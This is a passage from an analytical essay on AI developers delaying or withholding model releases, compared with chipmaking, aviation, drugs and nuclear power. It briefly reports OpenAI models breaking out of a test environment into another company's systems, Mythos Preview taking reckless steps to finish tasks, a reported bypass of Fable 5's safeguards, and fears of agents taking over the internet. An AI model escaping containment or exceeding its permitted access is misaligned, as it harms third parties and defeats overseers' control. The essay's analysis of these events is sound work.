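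The public got most of the improvement after about two months, while Anthropic continued to restrict the uses it considered most dangerous. A developer that can restrict only the dangerous uses gives up much less revenue than one that has to withhold the whole model. The filters also blocked some harmless requests, which Anthropic said it accepted to release Fable 5 sooner.

### Scarce chips, rivals and publicity

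Understanding AI suggests that Anthropic probably lacked the computing power to offer Mythos Preview widely, which may have been another reason, besides safety, to limit its release. A leaked draft of the announcement described the model as very expensive to serve, and Anthropic charged five times as much for it as for its previous best model. Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than doubled in under two months, from $14 billion to $30 billion, and the company was already reducing customers' usage limits at busy times.

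The launch of Fable 5 doesn't show which reason mattered more. By June, Anthropic had better safeguards, but it also charged 60% less for Fable 5 than for Mythos Preview, which suggests the new model was cheaper to run. Chips were still scarce, and Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough capacity.

A developer may also want to keep its methods from rivals. According to Understanding AI, competitors copied the main ideas behind OpenAI's o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, within months of its release. Anthropic's policy is that if it develops a model with significant new capabilities and no other company has released one like it, it will delay release until it has a strong safety case or loses its lead. Fable 5 also has filters against distillation by rivals. However, Google and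 Microsoft both received Mythos Preview, although only for cybersecurity work.

A company can also get good publicity by calling its model too dangerous to sell, because this tells customers and investors that it is ahead. However, some of Anthropic's investors evidently didn't think warnings about AI helped the business. They wanted its chief executive to talk less about the dangers, according to a report cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

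These motives are hard to separate because they all favoured a limited release. For the same reason, the limited release of Mythos Preview is weak evidence that a company would hold back a model when doing so meant giving up a lot. If Anthropic couldn't have served many more customers, it gave up little by limiting the release.

### Restrictions that the government imposed

The US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found and reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5 was suspended for 19 days.

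Anthropic complied, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that customers would regain access the next day.

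OpenAI had to limit access to its new models during the same weeks. On June 26, it offered the GPT-5.6 family only to about 20 organisations whose names it had shared with the government. The limit covered even Luna, the cheapest and least capable of the three models. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says that the government had asked for the limit and that such a process should not become the long-term default. Quartz (2026) reports that federal experts tested the models, OpenAI sent staff to Washington to answer questions, and the administration approved a public release on July 9.

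OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary, but it is better counted as restraint imposed from outside. The government had forced a rival to withdraw its best models two weeks earlier, so refusing would have been risky.

In both cases the developer wanted to sell its model, which supports step 3's assumption about developers' motives, but could not sell it freely until the government agreed. That counts against the idea that nobody can stop a release, although the restrictions lasted less than three weeks and customers still had models that were nearly as good.

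### OpenAI slows down its own work

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 went further than a delayed release because it also affected research. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and gained access to another company's systems. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards.

A separate problem arose with Astra, an unreleased model that had not been part of the incident. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

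OpenAI's largest planned round of reinforcement learning stayed on hold until August 28. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also began to monitor its models more closely, which required extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

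OpenAI accepted these drawbacks while its main rival, Anthropic, carried on. Anthropic said on August 14 that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. A developer that cared only about winning would have had little reason to stop. OpenAI may have paused partly because it had published its safety policy in December 2023, long before it knew which model would reach the threshold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the policy committed the company to pausing development once a model reached that threshold. This fits the decision models, in which committing to restraint is easier before a valuable model exists.

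The pause may also have served OpenAI's interests. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of the company's researchers would have left without it (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Several senior safety staff had already left.

The pause was short and partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs under stricter controls and kept its plan to release Astra. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, but that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in tests where people tried to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The phased release began two days later with businesses, so that they could repair weaknesses in their systems first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Only a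 small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

### Thirteen days for defenders

By the autumn, all three companies had given defenders early access to a powerful model. In July, Google had reserved a specialised model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners (Paganini, 2026, *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI*). On October 28, it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, its most capable model so far, and gave it only to selected cybersecurity teams.

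Google planned to add more users through its Fairwind programme for governments, large technology platforms and operators of critical infrastructure. Cornelißen (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, reports that the programme had over 650 partners, who had to pass a background check and keep records of how they used the models. Other customers could still use Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had released to everyone two weeks earlier. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, notes that Carbon still won publicity by topping a prominent ranking of AI models while hardly anyone could use it.

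Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to developers, businesses and subscribers to its $100-a-month plan on November 10 (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that the model was also going through the US government's voluntary testing process, so Google may not have had full control over the timing.

Thirteen days is enough time for a good model to find many flaws, but many organisations need much longer to test a repair and install it on every machine. A company that chose the delay only to protect its customers' systems would probably have waited longer. The short delay makes more sense as a compromise between giving defenders some advantage and not losing sales to rivals.

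### Models that only the developer uses

Anthropic disclosed two unreleased models in a risk report in August 2026. It described one of them, Model 2, as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a smaller gain than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 "heavily" for writing code, running agents and producing data, but the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release.

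Model 2 is the clearest case of a modest gain that Anthropic found worth using internally but apparently not worth selling. The release rule can explain this. Staff can start using a new version without new contracts or customer support, and they can tolerate faults that would annoy customers. To release it externally, Anthropic also has to test its filters against misuse by strangers and keep enough chips available to meet demand. If a better model is a few months away, these costs may exceed the extra revenue.

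Developers also use models internally before selling them. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its announcement in April, and Understanding AI describes a few dozen significant incidents in which the model took reckless steps to finish a task. Most of the public learned about the model and these incidents at the same time. In 2024, Anthropic reportedly kept its more powerful Opus models for its own use while selling the smaller Sonnet models. It later released Opus models again, perhaps because OpenAI had become more competitive.

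### Gains that weren't worth the cost

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and charged developers $75 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $150 per million of output. Two months later, it released GPT-4.1, which did about as well or better on many tasks and cost $2 and $8 respectively. OpenAI had deployed GPT-4.5, as step 3 predicts, but withdrew it from its developer interface that July because most developers could get similar results for much less. Some ChatGPT subscribers could still use it.

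Meta previewed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, in April 2025. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, and that some staff doubted whether the gain over earlier versions justified releasing it. Meta then moved on to other models without releasing Behemoth. If cost was the reason, the expected benefit must have been too small to cover even the remaining work and the expense of running such a large model, since the money already spent on training should not have affected the decision.

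Google may have skipped a version as well. In July 2026, it was testing Gemini 3.5 Pro with partners but said its team was already focusing on the next generation, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4*. In September, Fortune reported that Google had repeatedly delayed its latest Pro model, and in October the company released Gemini 4 Argon. Google may have preferred to wait for the better model, or technical problems may have caused the delays.

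Anthropic's other unreleased model, Model 1, is not a counterexample to step 3, because if a new version is no better than the existing one, there is no gain to deploy. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos 5 and that Anthropic didn't expect to use it widely inside or outside the company.

### The gap between inside and outside

In the testable version of step 3 from the first section, the developer releases an improvement within a year. The powerful models that developers intended to sell in 2026 passed this test. Outsiders got most of the improvement after a wait of between 13 days and about two months, but the most dangerous cybersecurity abilities were not released in that time. Behemoth failed the test, and Model 2 probably will too unless Anthropic changes its plans.

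Developers restrained their own use far less than their customers' use. OpenAI's pause stopped some internal work for a few weeks. The US government's order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it must have interrupted some internal use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the other cases, the known restrictions applied to customers. Developers often release models late or with limits, but they usually start using them internally before release and continue to do so.

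This gap matters for takeoff speed because the laboratory's own staff can use an unreleased model to build the next one. In August, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its products and internal systems. The company estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If a model makes research 1.5 times as fast and the developer keeps it from the public for two months, the staff will do as much research in that time as they would have done in three months without it.

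Holding back a release can speed up research, since the developer can run experiments on chips it would otherwise need for customers. The developer would eventually buy fewer new chips because of the lost revenue, but none of the delays in 2026 lasted long enough for this to make much difference. The delays gave defenders time to repair software and probably did little to slow development of the next model.

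OpenAI's pause was different because it covered training. Two weeks without reinforcement learning on the latest models directly delays their successors, regardless of which models customers are using. Restrictions of this kind matter much more for slowing a takeoff than a product's release date does.

### What outsiders don't hear about

The public record is a poor guide to how often developers release their improvements, use them only internally or drop them. Suppose a laboratory builds ten improved versions in a year, releases four, uses one internally and drops the other five without announcing them. It has released 40% of its improvements. Outsiders who hear only about the releases will put the share at 100%, or at 80% if the laboratory also discloses the internal model.

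Publicity can also distort the picture in the opposite direction, because journalists write more about a model that a company calls too dangerous to release than about a routine update. A list of famous cases therefore overstates how often companies restrict releases. The stated reasons for restrictions are also weak evidence, since they come mostly from the companies, which would rather announce that a model is too powerful than that it is too expensive or disappointing.

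Internal deployment is the hardest part to observe. Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it in its risk report. A company that published no such report could use a model internally for months without customers, rivals or the public knowing it existed.

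## Case histories: improvements that other industries left unused

Meta set Behemoth aside only about a year and a half ago, so it's too early to tell whether anyone will return to the improvement it offered. Other industries gave up improvements much longer ago, in some cases because the gain no longer paid for itself and in others because a law or social norm ruled it out.

### Supersonic airliners

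Concorde, which Britain and France developed, flew at twice the speed of sound and took about three and a half hours from London to New York, half as long as an ordinary jet. Any large airline could have ordered it, but only British Airways and Air France flew it, with 14 aircraft between them. It carried about 100 passengers and burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. If a seat cost $3,000 more than on a slower jet, a passenger had to value each hour saved at over $850 for the extra fare to be worth paying.

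Noise made the business harder because the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, leaving mainly ocean routes. Congress had already stopped paying for an American rival in 1971, and the Soviet supersonic airliner carried passengers for only seven months. Concorde retired in 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since. They may return, because the US president ordered regulators in 2025 to lift the ban and the company Boom is developing a new airliner.

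Air forces never gave up supersonic flight. Fighter pilots gain far more from speed than business travellers do, so the technology was worth its cost for military use but not for business travel.

### Leaving the chip frontier

The chip industry is a closer comparison with AI because its gains came in regular steps, each needing more research than the last. The industry kept paying for denser chips, but most companies in it stopped doing so. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) count 25 companies with a leading-edge factory in 2002–2003 and four by 2014–2016.

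They think rising fixed costs are a very plausible cause. The cost of a leading-edge factory, including developing the manufacturing process, rose by about 13% a year, while the chip market grew by 5%. At those rates, the cost doubles relative to the market about every nine years. If the companies had equal shares of the market, the number that could afford a factory would halve about every nine years, falling from 25 to about ten over the period. The actual fall was steeper, probably because many companies had much less than an equal share.

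IBM lost $700 million on its two main chip plants during 2013 and 2014, according to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and then paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chipmaking.

GlobalFoundries is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed and sold by others. In August 2018 it too stopped developing the most advanced chips. It had been preparing to make "7 nm" chips, a generation whose name no longer corresponds to any length on the chip. Executives had expected limited production by the end of that year, according to IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*, and the company had installed at least one of the very expensive machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. It stopped anyway and cut 5% of its staff (Shilov and Cutress, 2018, *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development*).

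GlobalFoundries (2018) said it lacked customers because most chip designers wanted to get more out of each generation before paying the high cost of designing for the next. This fits the release rule, since the remaining work would have cost more than expected sales would have brought in.

Older chips were also good enough for many buyers. The cost per transistor stopped falling as quickly around 2012, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026), so a denser chip no longer automatically meant cheaper computing. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School told Communications of the ACM that more and more customers were deciding they didn't need the most advanced process. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC was still supporting a process it had introduced 20 years earlier.

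GlobalFoundries has stayed out of leading-edge chipmaking for eight years, but its exit didn't stop other companies. TSMC had begun to offer 7 nm chips the year GlobalFoundries left, and AMD, once GlobalFoundries' biggest customer for processors, moved all its 7 nm work to TSMC. Paolo Gargini, who led the industry's technology roadmap, told Communications of the ACM that two suppliers were enough and that GlobalFoundries had been doing nothing special.

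A company's exit can even help the competitors that stay. If four equal companies share a market and one leaves, each of the others can spread the cost of its next factory over a third more sales. The same would apply to AI if one developer stopped improving its models and its customers moved to rivals.

### Intel's change of mind

Thompson and Spanuth calculated that, if these trends continued, the market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer at some point between 2026 and 2032. They meant this as a sign that the trends couldn't last. In 2026, TSMC, Samsung and Intel were all still leading-edge manufacturers.

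Intel came close to leaving leading-edge chipmaking. In July 2025, it warned investors that it "may pause or discontinue" its next manufacturing process, 14A, if it couldn't find a significant outside customer, according to CRN's *Intel's Earnings Bombshell*. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told staff in *Steps in the Right Direction* that there would be "no more blank checks" and that spending on 14A would depend on confirmed customer commitments.

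A year later, Tan committed Intel to mass production of 14A in 2028, a year earlier than planned. According to 台灣產經新聞網's *英特爾確認提前一年於2028年量產14A晶片* (2026), Elon Musk had announced in April that Tesla and SpaceX would use 14A for AI chips. In November, Tan said that Intel had also signed its first outside customer for the current process, 18A (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*).

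By May 2026, demand for AI was high enough that the production of AI chips limited how fast companies could add computing power, as CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) explains. The US government had also acquired a large stake in Intel, and Intel (2026) lists that stake among the risks to its business. GlobalFoundries had stopped when too few customers wanted the next generation, but Intel had enough demand to continue. An improvement that is unprofitable today may therefore become profitable later, but only if a company is still able to make it.

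### Bigger wafers

Chipmakers print many chips at once on a round slice of silicon called a wafer. In the 2000s the largest wafers were 300 mm across. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, and Cadence cited a cost model that estimated a saving of 20% to 25%. Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2008 to aim for a transition starting in 2012, according to *Intel, Samsung, TSMC Reach Agreement for 450mm Wafer Manufacturing Transition* (2008).

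With IBM, GlobalFoundries and New York State, they set up a consortium to test new equipment. Suppliers were expected to deliver more than 25 machines in 2013, according to the consortium's own briefing, G450C (2013). But Intel pulled back in 2014, and the consortium wound down at the end of 2016. An analyst quoted in *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017) thought the idea was "probably dead for another five to 10 years". Ten years later, no company makes chips on 450 mm wafers.

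Chipmakers had two reasons not to switch to larger wafers: the cost of a complete set of new machines for each factory, and rivalry between companies. In an oral history interview described by SemiWiki, Shang-Yi Chiang, TSMC's former head of research, recalled telling the company's founder in 2013 that larger wafers had once helped TSMC against smaller competitors, but that its remaining competitors, Intel and Samsung, were both bigger. He argued that the change would tie up too many of TSMC's researchers, while Intel could spare more. TSMC decided against it after more than ten internal meetings. This is one participant's memory, but it fits what TSMC did.

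Competition is usually a reason to deploy in the four-step argument, but here it helped stop an improvement. The decision was the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. One developer can release a harmful AI model alone, but a new wafer size needed the support of Intel, TSMC, Samsung and the companies that make the machines. If each of these four parties had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all four would agree only 41% of the time. Most improvements to AI models need no such agreement, although a developer still depends on a few suppliers for its chips.

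### Better than the Beatles

New drugs have to compete with old ones. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. One of their explanations is the "better than the Beatles" problem. It would be hard to sell new pop songs if each had to be better than the Beatles, all the Beatles' records were free, and nobody ever tired of them. Old drugs similarly remain useful, and they become very cheap once their patents expire.

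A small improvement is also expensive to prove. Suppose the first drug for a disease raises the recovery rate from 50% to 70%. A trial needs about 90 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual standard of evidence. If a later drug raises the rate from 90% to 92%, the trial needs about 3,200 in each group. A company that could develop the later drug may reasonably decide not to, and its competitors face the same calculation, so the gain can stay unused indefinitely.

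However, Scannell and colleagues also blame cautious regulators and wasteful research, so their figures don't show how much of the decline comes from good existing drugs. Companies later developed drugs for diseases with poor treatments, where existing drugs were less of an obstacle.

AI customers can also keep using older models, which are cheap and sometimes free. But a developer can test a new model in days and needs no approval for most uses, so the barrier to adopting a small gain is much lower.

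### Gains that people could have had

Cost doesn't explain every case. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from the research group AI Impacts, collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but didn't pursue it because of harms to others.

Nuclear power is the largest example in which a country could have copied its neighbours. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that the countries that held back lost billions of dollars a year, as well as thousands of lives a year to coal smoke. It dates the resistance in the United States from 1964, when a utility cancelled a plant at Bodega Bay in California. France and China kept building reactors, but Italy turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors, the last of which shut in 2023.

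Restraint also slowed the improvement of nuclear power. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity reduced construction costs by a constant fraction. Regulation and public opposition then led to fewer plants and fewer experiments with new designs, so builders learned more slowly. Nuclear power stayed expensive, which gave countries another reason not to build it.

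The recombinant DNA moratorium was much shorter. In July 1974, the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, including some that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Any well-equipped laboratory could have continued and perhaps made an important discovery, but none is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules based on each experiment's risk. By 1982, Americans could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria. The moratorium delayed some research by months, and its supporters never meant it to be permanent.

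The norm against editing the genes of future children has lasted longer, but one scientist broke it. In 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and no one else is known to have repeated the experiment. Fertility clinics had little to gain by copying him, because the technique was immature and most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos tested instead. AI Impacts lists human genetic engineering as a plausible case but has not investigated it.

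Norms can also lose their force suddenly. Scientists avoided research on artificially cooling the planet for about three decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. The number of papers on the subject then rose more than 20-fold in two years, according to AI Impacts.

AI Impacts questions how strong the temptations were. Approving covid vaccines a month earlier could have saved many thousands of lives, and deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers might have made that possible. But a vaccine maker wouldn't have earned much more by finishing a month earlier. Similarly, replacing a coal plant with a nuclear one gives everyone nearby cleaner air, but the nuclear plant's owner can't charge them for it. In step 2 of the four-step argument, each gain is worth its cost to someone, but step 3 follows only if that party can also collect enough of the value.

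### How close these cases are to AI

The table compares these technologies on the features that matter most for restraint.

| Technology | Cost of entry | Visible to outsiders? | Military value | Speeds up its own research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chips | Billions of dollars | Factories and products are | High | Somewhat |
| Supersonic aircraft | Billions of dollars | Yes | High for fighters, low for airliners | No |
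| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars | Yes | Some, through its link to weapons | No |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | A good laboratory | Mostly through publications | High for biological weapons | Somewhat |
| Edited embryos | A fertility clinic and a gene-editing laboratory | Only if someone talks | Low | No |
| Leading AI models | Billions of dollars | Data centers are, but the work inside isn't | High | Yes, and increasingly |

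AI's cost of entry is most like chipmaking's, since only a few companies can afford to compete at the frontier. But catching up is much easier in AI. A company that wants to make 7 nm chips still needs an enormously expensive factory, whereas one that can't afford to match today's newest AI models may be able to do so within a year or two.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. AI Impacts points out that a nuclear plant under construction is easy to recognise, while a data centre training an AI model may look the same as one updating a search engine. Its best example of a government secretly doing what others condemned is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which continued while Western biologists debated the safety of recombinant DNA and after the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such weapons.

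Governments also pay for technologies with military value when commercial customers won't. GlobalFoundries received a $3.1 billion contract from the US Department of Defense and $1.575 billion in public subsidies after it left the frontier of chipmaking, according to Tom's Hardware's *The trailing edge foundry roadmap examined*. An AI developer that lost interest in a gain useful for cyberattacks might find a government willing to pay for it.

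The most important difference between AI and these industries is that a slightly better AI model can help with the next round of AI research. A slightly better heart drug or a faster airliner doesn't help its maker develop the next one. A slightly better model may therefore be worth building even if no customer would pay extra for it. For the same reason, limits on deployment may slow AI less than they slowed nuclear power, where builders learned mainly by building. In 2023, AI Impacts was very uncertain about how much such limits would hinder dangerous AI. Developers have since shown that they can use an unreleased model heavily in their own work.

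AI also pays back its investment sooner than nuclear power. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that a company can train and deploy a model within a year and probably break even a few years later, so politicians will find it harder to win support for strict rules on AI than they did for nuclear power. The comparison is reasonable, but the leading developers' spending has grown so fast that they may take longer to break even than the commenter expected.

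### The cases that nobody records

Companies in other industries, like those in AI, rarely announce the improvements they drop, so we can't tell from these histories how often this happens. TSMC even disguised its reasons for abandoning larger wafers. Chiang recalled that refusing outright would have made the company look backward, so it said it was shifting its focus to "advanced technology". Outsiders learned his account years later from a museum interview.

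Famous cases are unusual in the opposite way. People remember Concorde because it was beautiful and He Jiankui because he caused a scandal. AI Impacts chose its cases for the size of the incentive, so they involve fortunes and public battles and offer little evidence about small gains. Defenders of the four-step argument have a biased sample too. Barnett and colleagues cite the smelting process and the telephone, which are famous because people went on to use them. A useless idea that two inventors had independently would not have made the list.

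The bias matters less for claims that something always happens, because one good counterexample refutes such a claim, however we found it. The 450 mm wafer refutes the claim that someone always develops an available gain, though chipmakers would have had to spend billions more to get the savings. Germany's reactors refute the stronger claim that people always keep using what they have already built. The reactors worked, and their owners sued the government for compensation when a law required the plants to close.

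## Chances of a voluntary slowdown

Germany needed only its own parliament to close working nuclear reactors, but an AI slowdown would require developers in several countries to act together. They would also be giving up improvements they haven't made yet. Diminishing research returns make a slowdown easier in some ways and harder in others.

A slowdown also has very different effects depending on what developers slow.

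| What developers slow | Effect on the next model | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Delays it directly | Data centers are visible, but inspectors need to know what the chips are doing |
| Internal deployment | Takes away the help that AI gives researchers | Only with access to the company |
| External deployment | Little at first, though lower revenue later means fewer chips | Anyone can see whether a model is on sale |

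Outsiders can most easily check external deployment, which matters least for the pace of research.

### How diminishing returns could help

A developer that pauses research falls less far behind when the gains are small. Suppose two developers have equally efficient methods and one stops research for three months. If efficiency triples every year, the other gets 32% ahead. If efficiency grows by only 20% a year, as in the fifth year of the earlier frozen-effort example, it gets about 5% ahead. But the pause is also less useful in that case, because safety research has less to keep up with.

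Rising research costs also reduce the number of developers who have to agree to a slowdown. If each developer independently has an 80% chance of joining, the chance that all of them join is 11% with ten developers and 51% with three.

The most important advantage is that limits on chips and staff slow progress, as they did in the frozen-effort example. Governments can find large data centers, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so limiting computing power is much easier than stopping people from having ideas.

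### How they could get in the way

Followers can often catch up easily, which limits how long a leader can slow down without losing its lead. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and slows to half speed while its follower continues as before. After a year the two are level. The leader has spent 12 months on work that would have taken six, so it has gained six months for safety research. At a quarter of its normal speed, it would lose its lead after eight months but still gain six, because the time gained equals the lead however much the leader slows down.

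Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts this limit. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will "pull ahead". His warning is too pessimistic about followers that mostly copy, because they will also slow down if the leader gives them less to copy.

With small steps, a developer also has no obvious place to stop. A hundred improvements of 1% make a model 2.7 times as good, but none of them stands out as dangerous. A developer can choose a threshold in advance, as OpenAI did before it paused work on Astra, but can also revise the threshold later.

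Better methods weaken any limit on computing power. If a treaty caps the size of training runs and efficiency triples every year, after two years a run at the cap will achieve as much as one nine times as large did at the start. Cheating also gets easier, since a secret project that once needed 90,000 chips will need only 10,000. To compensate, governments would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year or limit research as well. If the treaty also froze research effort, diminishing returns would slow these gains. With a beta of 1, efficiency would rise only 3.2-fold in two years.

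### If AI research sustains its own acceleration

Most of these arguments change if AI does the research and r is above 1. In the earlier example with an r of 2, where efficiency doubles faster and faster, a developer three months ahead of its rival would be 22% more efficient after one year and 2.6 times as efficient after three. Waiting would therefore put a developer further behind as time went on. Followers would find it harder to catch up, unless they could steal or copy the leader's methods.

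Freezing the number of chips would no longer be enough. After three years, efficiency on the same chips would have risen 68-fold, so a project that once needed 100,000 chips would need about 1,500. Inspectors might well miss a project that small, though they could hardly miss one with 100,000 chips.

Governments would also have less time to negotiate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. If governments spent the first 18 months of this example negotiating a treaty, efficiency would roughly triple during the talks. If they started 18 months later and took just as long, it would rise 21-fold during the talks.

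An acceleration might at least offer a clearer place to stop, at the point where AI can do the research without people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds its own successors. These limits would have to cover AI that companies use internally, so regulators would need access to the companies to enforce them.

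### Slower growth in computing power

If there is no such acceleration, a limit on computing power could cause long delays. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how long, measuring capability by METR's time horizon. In their model, developers can lengthen the horizon by using more computing power for training or by finding better algorithms. They find algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing power. Once growth is steady, this gives

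$$g_Y = e\,(1 + r)\,g_C$$

Here g_Y is the growth rate of the time horizon, g_C is the growth rate of computing power, and r is the return to research. The term e, estimated at about 0.45, is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training uses 1% more computing power. If e and r stay constant, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Suppose models can do 16-hour tasks, and the length of the tasks they can do doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025. Models will reach 160-hour tasks, about a month of work, in just under two years. If computing power grows half as fast, this will take almost four years. Reaching 1,600-hour tasks will take almost eight years instead of almost four, so the delay is longer for more distant milestones.

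Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. Under these forecasts, models reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. OpenAI was forecasting its budget, not planning restraint, but a treaty that slowed the growth of computing power by the same amount would cause the same delay in the model.

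To test the assumption that e is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had used nearly the same algorithms for every size. A single value of e fitted the results well over about four orders of magnitude of computing power, although the gains flattened slightly at the top. When they allowed for the flattening, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. They also considered the possibility that progress depends on human researchers as well as experiments. In that case, halving the growth of computing power cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

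*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure, contains a similar result. If the horizon took twice as long to double, models would reach month-long tasks 4.8 years later. If the horizon were half as long but kept growing at the same rate, the delay would be only 0.6 years. A lasting slowdown in growth would therefore delay progress much more than a pause of a few months after which developers return to their old pace.

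The dates are probably too late, because time horizons have grown faster since 2023. The formula also can't describe a complete freeze, because it implies that progress would stop at once. In Jones's equation, progress continues at a falling rate.

Whitfill and colleagues rule out a self-sustaining acceleration by assuming that research depends on computing power, not labour. METR's finding that AI has probably sped up Anthropic's progress makes this assumption harder to defend. If AI researchers can get more out of each experiment, the delays will be shorter.

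### Promises that depend on rivals

Many readers understood earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that those versions set out capability levels and the protections each level required. If a model reached a threshold and Anthropic couldn't be certain that it was safe, the company would stop training it.

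Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter objected that Anthropic's staff had never described the old pledge as depending on other companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

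Other developers had already included similar conditions. OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

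These conditions are reasonable for a company that thinks it would lose its influence by falling behind. But together they let one careless developer give all the others a reason to relax their precautions. They also allow a company to take fewer precautions if its rivals do, but don't oblige it to slow down if its rivals slow down.

### Nine hours in September

On September 12, 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies said they wanted to go slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's models had attacked another company's systems. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of badly behaved agents could take over the entire internet.

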